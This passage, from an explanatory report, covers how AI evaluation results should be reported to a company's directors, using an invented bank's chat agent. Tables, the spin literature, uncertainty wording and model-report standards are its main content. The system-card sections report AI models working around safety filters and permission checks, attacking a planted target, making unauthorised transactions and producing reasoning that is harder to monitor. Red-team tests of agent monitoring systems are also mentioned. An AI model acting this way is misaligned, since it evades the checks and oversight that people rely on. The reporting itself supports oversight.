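| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access | What access, time and money the evaluators had | 0.35 |
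| Integrity | How the company chose the evaluators and who paid them | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and none did so thoroughly. Three of METR's own early reports scored zero on this, although its 2026 reviews explain their terms at length. Limitations scored 1.30, higher than any of the six features, and 18 of the 20 reports mentioned some. This fits Navaie's finding that admitting weaknesses is much more common than showing who checked the work.

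The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not its quality. A report that says nobody reviewed it, and explains why, would get full marks for review. A committee can use an audit card to decide how much to rely on a result, but it can't treat a complete card as a pass.

For the invented bank, the card would fit on half a page. The line on access would probably be the most useful. If the outside tester had three days and no connection to the payment system, its failure to find a double refund is weak evidence that double refunds can't happen.

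### The case for in-house evaluators

The strongest reason to use a company's own evaluators is that they know things outsiders don't think to ask about. METR learned from private correspondence that an automated scan of Opus 4.6's training environments had failed on 4% of them, and that Anthropic's staff had then looked those over. It also learned that one set of experiments was flawed in its method, so the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected flaws in other experiments. DeepMind's reviewers, by contrast, spent part of their four person-months reconstructing information that DeepMind's staff could perhaps have given them in an afternoon.

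In-house teams can also work before a launch. METR spent about three weeks on the sabotage review and seven on the research review, when the model was already in public use. At the hypothetical bank, an in-house tester who notices on Monday that all the simulated customers write in standard English can run tests on Tuesday with some who write differently.

But insiders' knowledge doesn't remove their bias. Anthropic's own staff wrote the survey that steered people towards a reassuring answer, and their managers and colleagues wanted to release the model. Insiders can also become so used to a weakness that they stop seeing it as one.

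Companies can get some of both advantages by bringing in outsiders. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities.

The invented bank could have its in-house testers and an outside tester each list the weaknesses in the evidence before seeing the other's list. Barrett's review team recommends that outsiders form their own view first, so that the developer's account doesn't influence them. Comparing the lists gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. If the in-house team lists 12 weaknesses, the outsider lists 10 and six are on both lists, the estimated total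 is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because obvious weaknesses tend to end up on both lists and subtle ones on neither. If only two weaknesses were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and the committee would have good reason to keep looking before letting the agent issue refunds.

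## Optimistic framing: how accurate numbers mislead

The invented bank's committee could have a complete list of weaknesses and still be too confident, because directors also react to the wording around the figures. Spin is wording or selection that makes results look more favourable than the data support, and it can mislead even when every number is accurate.

The term "spin" comes from politics and public relations. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, apply it to scientific papers and include unintentional spin. They think it is almost impossible to tell whether a writer misunderstood the statistics, copied a common practice or meant to mislead, although spin often favours the writer's own interests. A director can therefore object to spin in a report without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

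### Spin, error, lying and justified confidence

The invented bank's best filter scored 94% when the engineers picked it. If a manager types 98% by accident, that is an error, and anyone with the test log can correct it. If the manager knows the score was 94% and writes 98%, that is a lie. If the manager writes 94% but leaves out that this was the best of 20 versions, that is spin, and checking the winning filter's log would confirm the figure without revealing the omission.

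Confident, favourable wording isn't spin when the results support it. The whole interval around the fictional bank's 83% score is above the committee's 70% pass mark. The bank can therefore report that "the agent clears the pass mark", and a director who read the full results would probably agree.

One practical test for spin is to have someone read the summary first and then the full results. If they become much less confident in the summary's claims, the summary was spun. The reader should work outside the project team and know some statistics, because someone who doesn't understand uncertainty intervals may not change their mind when they should.

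Reporting every failed test reduces selective reporting but doesn't prevent spin, because a writer can still open the report with a flattering sentence and put the failures many pages later.

### Common forms

Each line in the middle column could be true of the invented bank's agent.

| Form | Spun line | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Missing denominator | "Testers found only three privacy leaks" | They ran 300 conversations, so the rate is 100 times the committee's limit |
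| Relative instead of absolute change | "Refund errors fell by half" | They fell from 2 to 1 in 1,000 conversations, still ten times the limit |
| Best run instead of typical run | "The agent resolved 91% of disputes" | The other four runs scored 78% to 84% |
| "No evidence of" | "We found no evidence of discrimination" | Nobody tested for it |
| Passed threshold without its margin | "The filter met its 90% target" | It scored just over 90% on 400 requests, and the true rate could be 87% |
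| Claim wider than the test | "The agent understands our customers" | It answered 100 questions about fees, lost cards and disputed payments |
| One score for everything | "Overall safety score: 92" | An excellent privacy result is hiding a poor one on refunds |

Boutron and Ravaud note that the choice between reporting relative and absolute change matters most when the starting risk is low, as it often is with serious AI harms. Cutting errors from two to one per million conversations is a 50% improvement, but it prevents only one error per million. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) cites evidence that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks better when they are given as absolute rates, and as frequencies such as "3 out of 10" rather than percentages.

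AI marketing often makes broader claims than the tests support. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026), Abdu and Jacobs give the example of GPT-4 passing the bar exam. Lawyers do many things the exam doesn't test, but the headlines encouraged readers to think of GPT-4 as a lawyer. Abdu and Jacobs consider this stretch from a narrow result to a broad claim a deliberate feature of AI evaluations, which companies use to sell products and reassure governments. They argue from examples and don't measure how often it happens.

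*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The brief separates things that testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. For the hypothetical bank, "resolved 83 of 100 cases" is a measurement, while "understands our customers" is a claim about an abstract quality, which may be true but can't be established by 100 cases.

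A single overall score can mislead even when every part of it is sound. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, point out that a model may improve sharply in one respect while getting worse in another, and that a combined score hides this and encourages overconfidence. They accept that regulators and buyers want simple ratings for good reasons. A committee paper can give a simple rating if it also gives the worst component score.

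### One set of results, two summaries

Suppose the invented bank's project team briefs the committee after the test of 520 conversations and before the larger one. The team has also retested the winning filter on 400 new requests, and it knows that the agent's previous version resolved 75 of the 100 cases. One manager writes:

> The upgraded agent makes 32% fewer mistakes than the previous version and performs on a par with our staff. Extensive testing found no evidence of harmful errors. The filter blocks up to 94% of bad requests. Harm to customers is unlikely, and the agent is ready to launch.

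Another manager has the same data and writes:

> We can't yet show that the agent meets our limit of 1 harmful error in 10,000 conversations. We found none in 520, which only rules out rates above about 1 in 174. Another 60 conversations timed out and aren't included. The agent resolved 83 of 100 cases and the previous version resolved 75, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff resolved 81 in half their usual time per case and 91 at their normal pace. The filter blocked 361 of 400 new requests, so about one in ten gets through. We recommend launching the agent to answer questions, with staff approving refunds.

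The spun version contains no false figure. It differs from the plain one in eight places:

| Spun summary | Plain summary | Effect of the spun wording |
|---|---|---|
| "32% fewer mistakes" | 83 right, against 75 | Makes a gap of 8 points look large, although its interval runs from about −3 to +19 |
| "on a par with our staff" | 81 at half the usual time, 91 at normal pace | Uses only the weaker staff score |
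| "Extensive testing" | 520 conversations | Replaces the denominator with an adjective |
| "no evidence of harmful errors" | Can't yet show that the agent meets the limit | Lets a null result pass for proof of safety |
| Nothing | 60 conversations timed out | Hides a tenth of the conversations |
| "up to 94%" | 361 of 400, about 90% | Reports the best of 20 versions instead of the retest |
| "unlikely" | Rates above 1 in 174 ruled out | Gives no number to compare with the limit |
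| "ready to launch" | Launch without refund powers | Claims more than the team tested |

A director who read only the spun version would have little reason to hesitate before approving refund powers. The plain version is more than twice as long, but its first sentence gives the most important finding, so a director who read no further would still be better informed.

### What spin does to readers

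Most experiments on spin come from medicine. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, used 30 reports of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose abstract (summary) ended with a favourable conclusion. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians, who had all run or reviewed research, to read one version and rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Those who read the spun version rated the benefit 0.71 points higher.

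The same readers also rated the trial as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full paper. Some of them had probably noticed something odd, but on average they still viewed the treatment more favourably.

*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) describes similar tests on members of an online community for patients and caregivers, using real news stories about drugs and rewritten versions. The effects were two to three times as large. But a trial with 622 primary care doctors in Japan found almost no effect.

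| Readers | What they read | Extra points out of 10 when spun | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clinicians | Abstracts of cancer trials | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.35 |
| 300 patients and caregivers | News of laboratory and animal studies | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| 300 patients and caregivers | News of early trials without random assignment | 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| 300 patients and caregivers | News of later randomised trials | 2.3 | 1.4 to 3.2 |
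| 622 doctors in Japan | Abstracts that stated the main result clearly | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.42 |

The news trials probably overstate the effect of the spin itself, because the researchers removed spin from the stories and also added a warning if the original had none. One such warning was that fewer than 10% of drugs in preliminary studies reach patients. Only about 1% of the people invited took part, and most were women over 50.

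The Japanese result is the most useful one for a committee. The researchers made sure that both versions of each abstract gave the main result, adding it where the original had left it out. The overstated conclusions then had no measurable influence on how the doctors rated the treatment, and the doctors judged those conclusions less valid. This suggests that directors can resist a flattering conclusion if the main result is next to it, but the explanation isn't certain because nobody compared abstracts with and without the main result on the same readers.

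Statistical significance can sway readers as much as spin does. In *The influence of the statistical significance of results and spin*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) wrote four abstracts about an imaginary trial of two drugs for back pain. The drugs differed by 1.31 points in every abstract. The p-value was 4% in two abstracts, just within the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 6% in the other two, just outside it. They added spin to one abstract in each pair.

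Of the 404 people assigned to read an abstract, 297 finished. They favoured the drug unless the result wasn't significant and the text wasn't spun, even though the evidence for the drug was nearly the same in all four abstracts. At the invented bank, an agent that scores 71% against a 70% pass mark would be almost as good as one that scores 69%, but directors who see only "passed" and "failed" would treat them very differently.

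These experiments measured opinions on a scale, and a changed rating doesn't always change a decision. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports, found only two that examined spin's effect on readers.

No published experiment seems to have tested how directors or officials read AI evaluation results. The closest is a study of users, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), in which Morabito, McDonald and colleagues recruited 162 people online and gave each one of six AI models. Before using the model, participants saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw the correct page, a third saw the page for a stronger model, and a third saw the page for a weaker one.

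Before using a model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Everyone then used their model to create an image, write a message and invent acronyms, and the gap in ratings narrowed but didn't close. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually had, not on how it was described. How much a person's opinion changed was almost unrelated to the quality of their work, and depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it.

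The participants were paid online workers doing short tasks with models that are now old, and a director who approves an agent may never use it. But the result affects how a company should interpret feedback from a pilot. If the fictional bank's project team tells staff that the new agent is the best on the market and then asks for their opinion, the answers will partly reflect that introduction. A committee told that staff love the agent should ask what staff heard about it beforehand.

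### "Likely", "unlikely" and ranges

The spun summary described harm to customers as "unlikely". Readers disagree widely about what such words mean. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. Official definitions differ too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66% to 100% at the UN's climate panel, and 60% to 90% at NATO.

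None of these scales was built for rare harms. Experts usually treat "unlikely" as a chance of 30% or less, so harm to a customer could be called "unlikely" even if it happened in 30% of conversations, which is 3,000 times the hypothetical bank's limit. Even the climate panel's strongest term, "virtually certain", starts at 99%, so an agent that was "virtually certain" to handle a conversation safely could still fail once in 100 conversations, or 100 times the limit.

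Giving readers a table that translates probability words into numbers helps only slightly, according to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. People still tend to read words for high probabilities as lower than the writer meant, and words for low probabilities as higher. Vague wording can therefore also make a safe system seem riskier than it is, because a director may take "very unlikely" to mean one in ten when the testers meant one in a thousand.

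Stating uncertainty with numbers works better than using words alone. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a fictional intelligence assessment. Their understanding was closer to the intended meaning when they saw a word with a numerical range, or the range alone, than when they saw only the word. Nevertheless, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people commonly prefer words to numbers when they describe uncertainty.

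One reason writers leave out ranges is the fear of looking unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this concern with 4,249 people. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature that gave a central figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and another read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

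Trust in the figure averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a verbal warning. The small drop with the range was not statistically significant in that experiment. When the researchers combined all four experiments, the range reduced trust slightly, but the verbal warning reduced it nearly four times as much. Trust in the people behind the figure hardly changed when the text gave a range.

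Adding the word "estimated" to a number did not make readers think it less certain. In an experiment with unemployment statistics, people found a figure no more uncertain when its range was four times as wide. They had no way of knowing what counted as a wide range for those statistics. Directors are in the same position with AI tests, so a range on its own may not help them much. Adding the pass mark, as in "between 74% and 89%, and our pass mark is 70%", lets them see whether the uncertainty matters.

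The researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers and a real unemployment rate. Readers who saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure about as much as those who saw 3.9% alone.

### How bad news softens on the way up

Spin is most common in reports of disappointing results. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, published in June 2026, found spin in 14 of the 22 reports with a non-significant main result and in 9 of the 46 with a significant one. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* looked only at trials with non-significant main results and found spin in 57% of the abstracts.

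Spin in one document is often repeated in the next. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* compared the journal abstracts, press releases and news stories for 41 trials. Seventeen abstracts contained spin, and 16 of the press releases and the related news stories repeated it. Among the 24 trials whose abstracts had no spin, only three press releases added any. The same people may have influenced both the abstract and the press release, so this doesn't prove that one caused the other. But it suggests that an organisation should check the first summary most carefully, because later writers mostly copy what they receive.

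People inside a company are also reluctant to pass on bad news, a tendency psychologists call the mum effect. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers for a paper published in 2007. The managers' answers implied that 60% of status reports were biased, with about 40% too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. The managers were describing their own habits, and may not have done so accurately.

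At the invented bank, one finding could change like this on its way to the committee:

1. The tester writes, "We found no harmful errors in 520 conversations, which is far too few to tell whether the agent meets the limit."
2. Her manager writes, "We found no harmful errors in 520 conversations. A larger test would add confidence."
3. The risk department writes, "No harmful errors found. Further testing planned."
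4. The dashboard shows a zero and a green light.

The second step did the most damage, because "would add confidence" implies that the committee already has some. Nobody after that step had enough information to restore the warning.

If a caveat passes through three people and each keeps it four times out of five, it reaches the committee only about half the time. The fictional bank could lose fewer caveats by sending the tester the final wording before the meeting and letting her write to the committee if she disagrees. Her manager may dislike this, so the committee has reason to make it a rule rather than rely on her courage.

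### When a regulator checks the claim

Spin can also break the law when a company uses it to sell a product. Workado, a US firm, sold a tool to detect AI-written text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

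A customer who relied on the claim would expect two wrong verdicts in every 100 but get 47. The FTC explained that Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing. The 98% figure could have been accurate for student essays and still have misled people who used the tool on blog posts, because the claim would then cover more kinds of writing than the test did.

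The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Under the order, Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the order, and file compliance reports for four years.

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI product summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is something an AI model makes up. After an investigation, the attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures if it advertises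 them.

The Workado case has both a claimed figure and a tested one, while the Texas case has only a claim. But that claim was strong enough that any hospital should have questioned it. By the rule of three, showing a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, each checked against the patient's record. The result also depends on what counts as severe. A buyer could have judged the claim by asking how many summaries were checked and how "severe" was defined.

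These cases concern advertising, and a misleadingly framed paper from a project team to its own directors is legally different. The FTC's standard would still suit the invented bank, which could require teams to have evidence for a claim when they write it and to keep that evidence.

### Alarm, hedging and gloom

Experiments on ranges suggest that candour is less likely to alarm directors and stop a good product than some managers fear. Van der Bles and colleagues found that ranges had no significant effect on readers' mood. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. The ranges may have slightly lowered trust in the numbers, but didn't affect trust in their source.

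Directors may react more strongly than members of the public reading the news, who had no launch to approve. A stronger reaction may be justified, because a range that extends below the pass mark is a good reason to hesitate.

The complaint that hedging hides the message is often justified. Directors cannot act on a general warning such as "Results should be interpreted with caution, as some uncertainty remains". In the experiments, vague warnings also reduced trust the most. A report can avoid this by beginning with what the committee can conclude and attaching each doubt to the number it affects. The plain summary above does this in its first two sentences. A shorter version, with no hedging, would be "The test is too small to show that the agent is safe enough to issue refunds".

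Pessimistic framing is also a bias, and it affects research on AI as much as company papers. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. The median paper tested models that trailed the best available at the time by about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on a general index of ability. Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader who learns that "AI fails at diagnosis" may be reading about a small, cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

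The gap was about a third as large among the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place, so part of the headline figure may come from the dates the researchers estimated for the rest. They also found no significant lean towards positive or negative findings in the papers. This suggests carelessness about scope more than hostility to AI, but the effect on a committee is the same. If the invented bank rejects a current agent because of a paper about an old one, its customers keep the slower service for no good reason.

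*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends negative framing for government decision-makers, because positive framing may make people take more risks. It gives an example from medicine, where patients are more willing to take a drug if they hear that 90% of people have no side effects. The comparison is presumably with hearing that 10% do have them, which is the same information.

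Optimistic framing misleads directors, but reporting only the failures biases them in the other direction. A writer can give both figures in one line, such as "blocks 90 of every 100 bad requests and lets 10 through". If the directors want extra caution, they can add it through the threshold or the weight they give to a bad launch, where everyone can see and debate the amount.

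## What published reports disclose and what a committee report should contain

A fair tone doesn't help directors if the report leaves out facts they need. Anyone can see how often this happens by comparing what different companies chose to include in their published model reports.

How well a company reports a test is separate from how good the test is. Suppose the invented bank's testers try 30 conversations, ask the engineer who built the agent to mark them, and describe all of this accurately. The test is close to worthless, but the report is complete enough for readers to see that they should ignore the result. If the bank instead ran a careful test of 30,000 conversations and told the directors only "testing complete, no issues", the report would rest on much better evidence, but the directors would have no way of knowing it.

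### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what model reports should include about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applies to benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on the drafts.

| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
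|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test bears on, which scores would rule it in or out, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, who marked the answers and how far the markers agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how hard they tried to get the model's best performance |
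| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human score and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and who disagreed |

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing otherwise. All the information has to be in one document, so a human baseline in somebody else's paper doesn't count. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer may show it privately to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

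McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting and warn that nobody should use the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

The criterion on ruling a danger in or out may be the most useful one for directors. Developers have to state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability or lacks it, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In the standard's worked example, a model answers multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, on which novices score 60%. A lower score rules the ability out, because real laboratory work is much harder than the questions. A higher score only means that more tests are needed, because a model can pass an easy test and still be poor at the work.

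The invented bank's test of 520 conversations is similarly lopsided. Two harmful errors would have been enough to show that the agent exceeds the committee's limit, because an agent at the permitted rate would make two or more in only about one in 770 such tests. But 520 conversations without a harmful error are far too few to show that the agent stays within the limit.

Developers also have to state which results would have changed their conclusion. In another worked example, a company lists five conditions before testing begins and sends them to the British and American government institutes. Meeting any three would have raised the model's risk level.

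The report should also describe disagreements among staff and how the developer handled them. If there were none, the developer has to say so. In the example for this criterion, three of eight members of a safety team dispute the risk rating. Three outside experts review both positions and uphold the rating by two to one, and the chief executive receives the majority and minority views in full. The developer keeps the rating but agrees to test the model again sooner.

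### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are now old. The paper counts 23 criteria, which matches the 28 if sets of alternatives, such as the criteria for human and for AI graders, are each counted once.

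Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports, eight of them in full. No report met any of the other seven. The count of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and no single test came close to it. The best-described test in the OpenAI report met, in full or in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best in the Anthropic report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Google report met 5 of 19.

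All three companies also reported a version of the same virology test but left out different information. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with a trained biologist. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. In one of those comparisons, the experts had taken a harder version of the test, which favored the model.

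The virology test also shows that a small choice of format can hide progress. OpenAI used questions with one right answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's developers later recommended requiring models to pick every right answer, and under that rule o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation because it had not yet been published, but a sentence about the easier format and its ceiling would have warned readers.

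None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The last omission matters most to directors, because without that statement they can't tell whether the tests could have led to a different decision.

The comparison is small, and the three researchers all helped write the standard they applied. They sent their marks to the companies and considered the objections, but another reader could still mark some criteria differently. The researchers also think that model reports have become more detailed over time. Because the reports came out before the standard, the comparison can't show whether the standard improves reporting.

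### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers far more results in much less depth. It presents software that collects published scores from leaderboards, testing tools and contributors, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and marks what is missing. The software covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The abstract gives the number of results as 101,843, and the main text gives 101,955.

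| What the software checked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Basic settings needed to run the test again | At least one was missing for 96.5% of results |
| Description of the benchmark | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information on the list |
| Number of parties reporting a score | One party only, for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark |
| Agreement where several organisations reported | Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups |

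The missing settings are simple ones, such as the amount of randomness allowed in the model's answers and the maximum answer length. Reports of agent tests never included the plan for the run or the limits on it. On the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, outside evaluators recorded 16.6% of the basic settings and developers recorded none.

These figures probably overstate the problem a little. A developer may have given the settings in a document that the software doesn't collect, so the 96.5% measures only what is missing from the public databases. The 5% cut-off for disagreement also doesn't account for differences due to chance. Neither limitation affects the finding that hardly anyone checks anyone else's scores.

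Results that come only from the developer are most common on benchmarks for agents, at 15.1%, and rare on safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. The invented bank, which is buying an agent, would therefore find independent evidence more easily on whether the model refuses harmful requests than on whether it can do the job.

Reuel and colleagues also trace each headline score to what the testers measured. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced portion of a version called MATH-500, as published by one leaderboard. The person who writes a paper for directors needs this detail, though the directors themselves don't.

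### Two model reports from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. Both cover more than STREAM does, but some of its criteria apply to them.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | Final version unless stated, with a note on which safeguard settings each section used | Notes where tests ran without the product's outer safeguards |
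| Uncertainty | Calls one result inconclusive in the summary | Gives 95% intervals for attempts to get past the model's refusals, but none beside its workplace results |
| Bad news in the summary | Lists several ways in which the model is worse than earlier ones | Reports that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor |
| Null results | Reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, with no number of attempts beside the claim | Warns that a test with no failures doesn't establish reliability |

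The result that Anthropic called inconclusive came from a test of whether the model could run a campaign to manipulate people. A version without refusal training scored within the range linked to the company's threshold for concern. Anthropic did not treat this as conclusive because the scores were close to the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, and putting them in the summary is better than leaving the result out. A committee would still need to know what the company does while the question is open, because an inconclusive result near a danger threshold does not justify less caution.

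In the same summary, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It also describes the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Even a rate that small can matter, since the invented bank would withhold refund powers at 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

OpenAI reported one null result well. Its testers took very hard hacking exercises and planted a second prize in part of the test equipment that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, made a substantial attack on the planted prize in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The older model serves as a positive control because its attacks show that the test can detect the behaviour. OpenAI still described the zero as limited evidence, because the exercise covered only two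 planted services in an unusual setting.

Other zeros in the same document have less support. Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of cases in simulated workplaces, but the table gives no interval or number of runs for that figure. The true rate could be as high as 0.6% if there were 500 runs, or nearly 6% if there were 50. Rounding adds another doubt, because one failure in 2,500 runs would also appear as 0.0%. The most relevant row for a bank is unauthorised transactions, which happened in 4.3% of cases for Astra and 7.4% for its predecessor, even with instructions on when to ask the user first. OpenAI made these tests deliberately adversarial, so 4.3% is not an estimate of everyday errors, but it is a good reason for the invented bank to run its own test.

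The OpenAI report also has a public change log. Six days after launch, the company expanded its account of what the alignment tests can't show, and on 22 September it corrected the model's health scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. Anyone who decided on launch day had the wrong health scores. The bank should assign somebody to check the log, because a buyer who reads the report only once will miss later corrections.

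### Why directors need a different document

Companies already write for more than one audience. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for Astra summarises the launch in seven points and refers readers to the full document. Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier Safety* page that it puts full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Anthropic's document is more than 200 pages long and opens with a four-page summary.

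Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use evaluation results, and those in policy jobs said they had little time to piece together technical details. The Evaluation Cards software therefore presents the same record to researchers as a list of missing settings and to other readers as a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Directors need different content as well as simpler wording. Engineers need the prompts and settings so they can check a result and reproduce it. Directors have to choose between actions, so they need to know what the options are, who objects to the recommended one, and when to review the matter. The AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators state at the start what question a test is meant to answer and which uses the result applies to, and that they disclose their relationship with the developer. All of that belongs in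 a director's paper. The rest can go into attachments, including Kaur's template for null results and an audit card on who did the testing.

### Fixing the threshold first

A paper for directors has to state the threshold and when the committee set it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

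*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a record for AI systems in high-stakes work and applies it to criminal justice. The team that deploys a system sets a minimum score for each quality it cares about and for the average, and records its reasons. Komarla and Szymanski write that when a team chooses the minimum, "an abstract commitment to quality becomes a number somebody has to defend". They also treat stopping without a release as a legitimate outcome that the final card should document. A project team that knows this in advance has less reason to keep adjusting the test until something passes.

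A single number isn't enough, because a test can end without settling the question. For the invented bank's larger test of 36,000 conversations, the committee can agree in advance what each count of harmful errors will mean:

| Harmful errors in 36,000 conversations | What the committee will conclude | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below 1 in 10,000 | The agent may issue refunds, if no other weakness stands in the way |
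| 1 to 7 | The test can't tell | Staff keep approving refunds and testing continues |
| 8 or more | The rate is above 1 in 10,000 | The agent goes back to the supplier |

An agent exactly at the limit would make no errors about 3% of the time and eight or more about 3% of the time, so both firm conclusions carry a small risk of being wrong. The middle band, from one to seven errors, is wide because the test is for rare errors. Even an agent with a fifth of the permitted error rate would land in it about half the time. Directors who want fewer inconclusive results can pay for a longer test, but they have to decide before they see the count.

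The committee may still change a threshold later. STREAM allows developers to revise an interpretation after registering it, as long as they disclose the change. The bank could follow the same rule by printing the old threshold next to the new one, with the reason.

### The invented bank's report

The invented bank's committee might receive the page below after the test of 520 conversations and before the larger test. All the figures and people in it are invented.

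| Customer chat agent | Report to the risk committee |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the agent go live, and may it issue refunds? |
| Answer | We have not shown that it meets the limit for issuing refunds. It meets the pass mark for answering questions. |
| Thresholds, set before testing | Refunds: at most 1 harmful error in 10,000 conversations. Questions: at least 70% right. |
| Result | The agent resolved 83 of 100 cases. The true rate is probably between 74% and 89%. |
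| Comparison | Staff resolved 81 of the same cases in half their usual time and 91 at their normal pace. Either gap could be chance. We have not measured how often staff make harmful errors. |
| Harm we looked for and did not find | No harmful errors in 520 conversations. This rules out rates above about 1 in 174, or 1 in 140 if graders miss a fifth of errors, as they did in a check. |
| Failures and attempts | Engineers built 20 filters, which blocked 86% to 94% of bad requests. The best blocked 361 of 400 (90%) when we tested it again. We left out 60 conversations in which the payment system timed out. |
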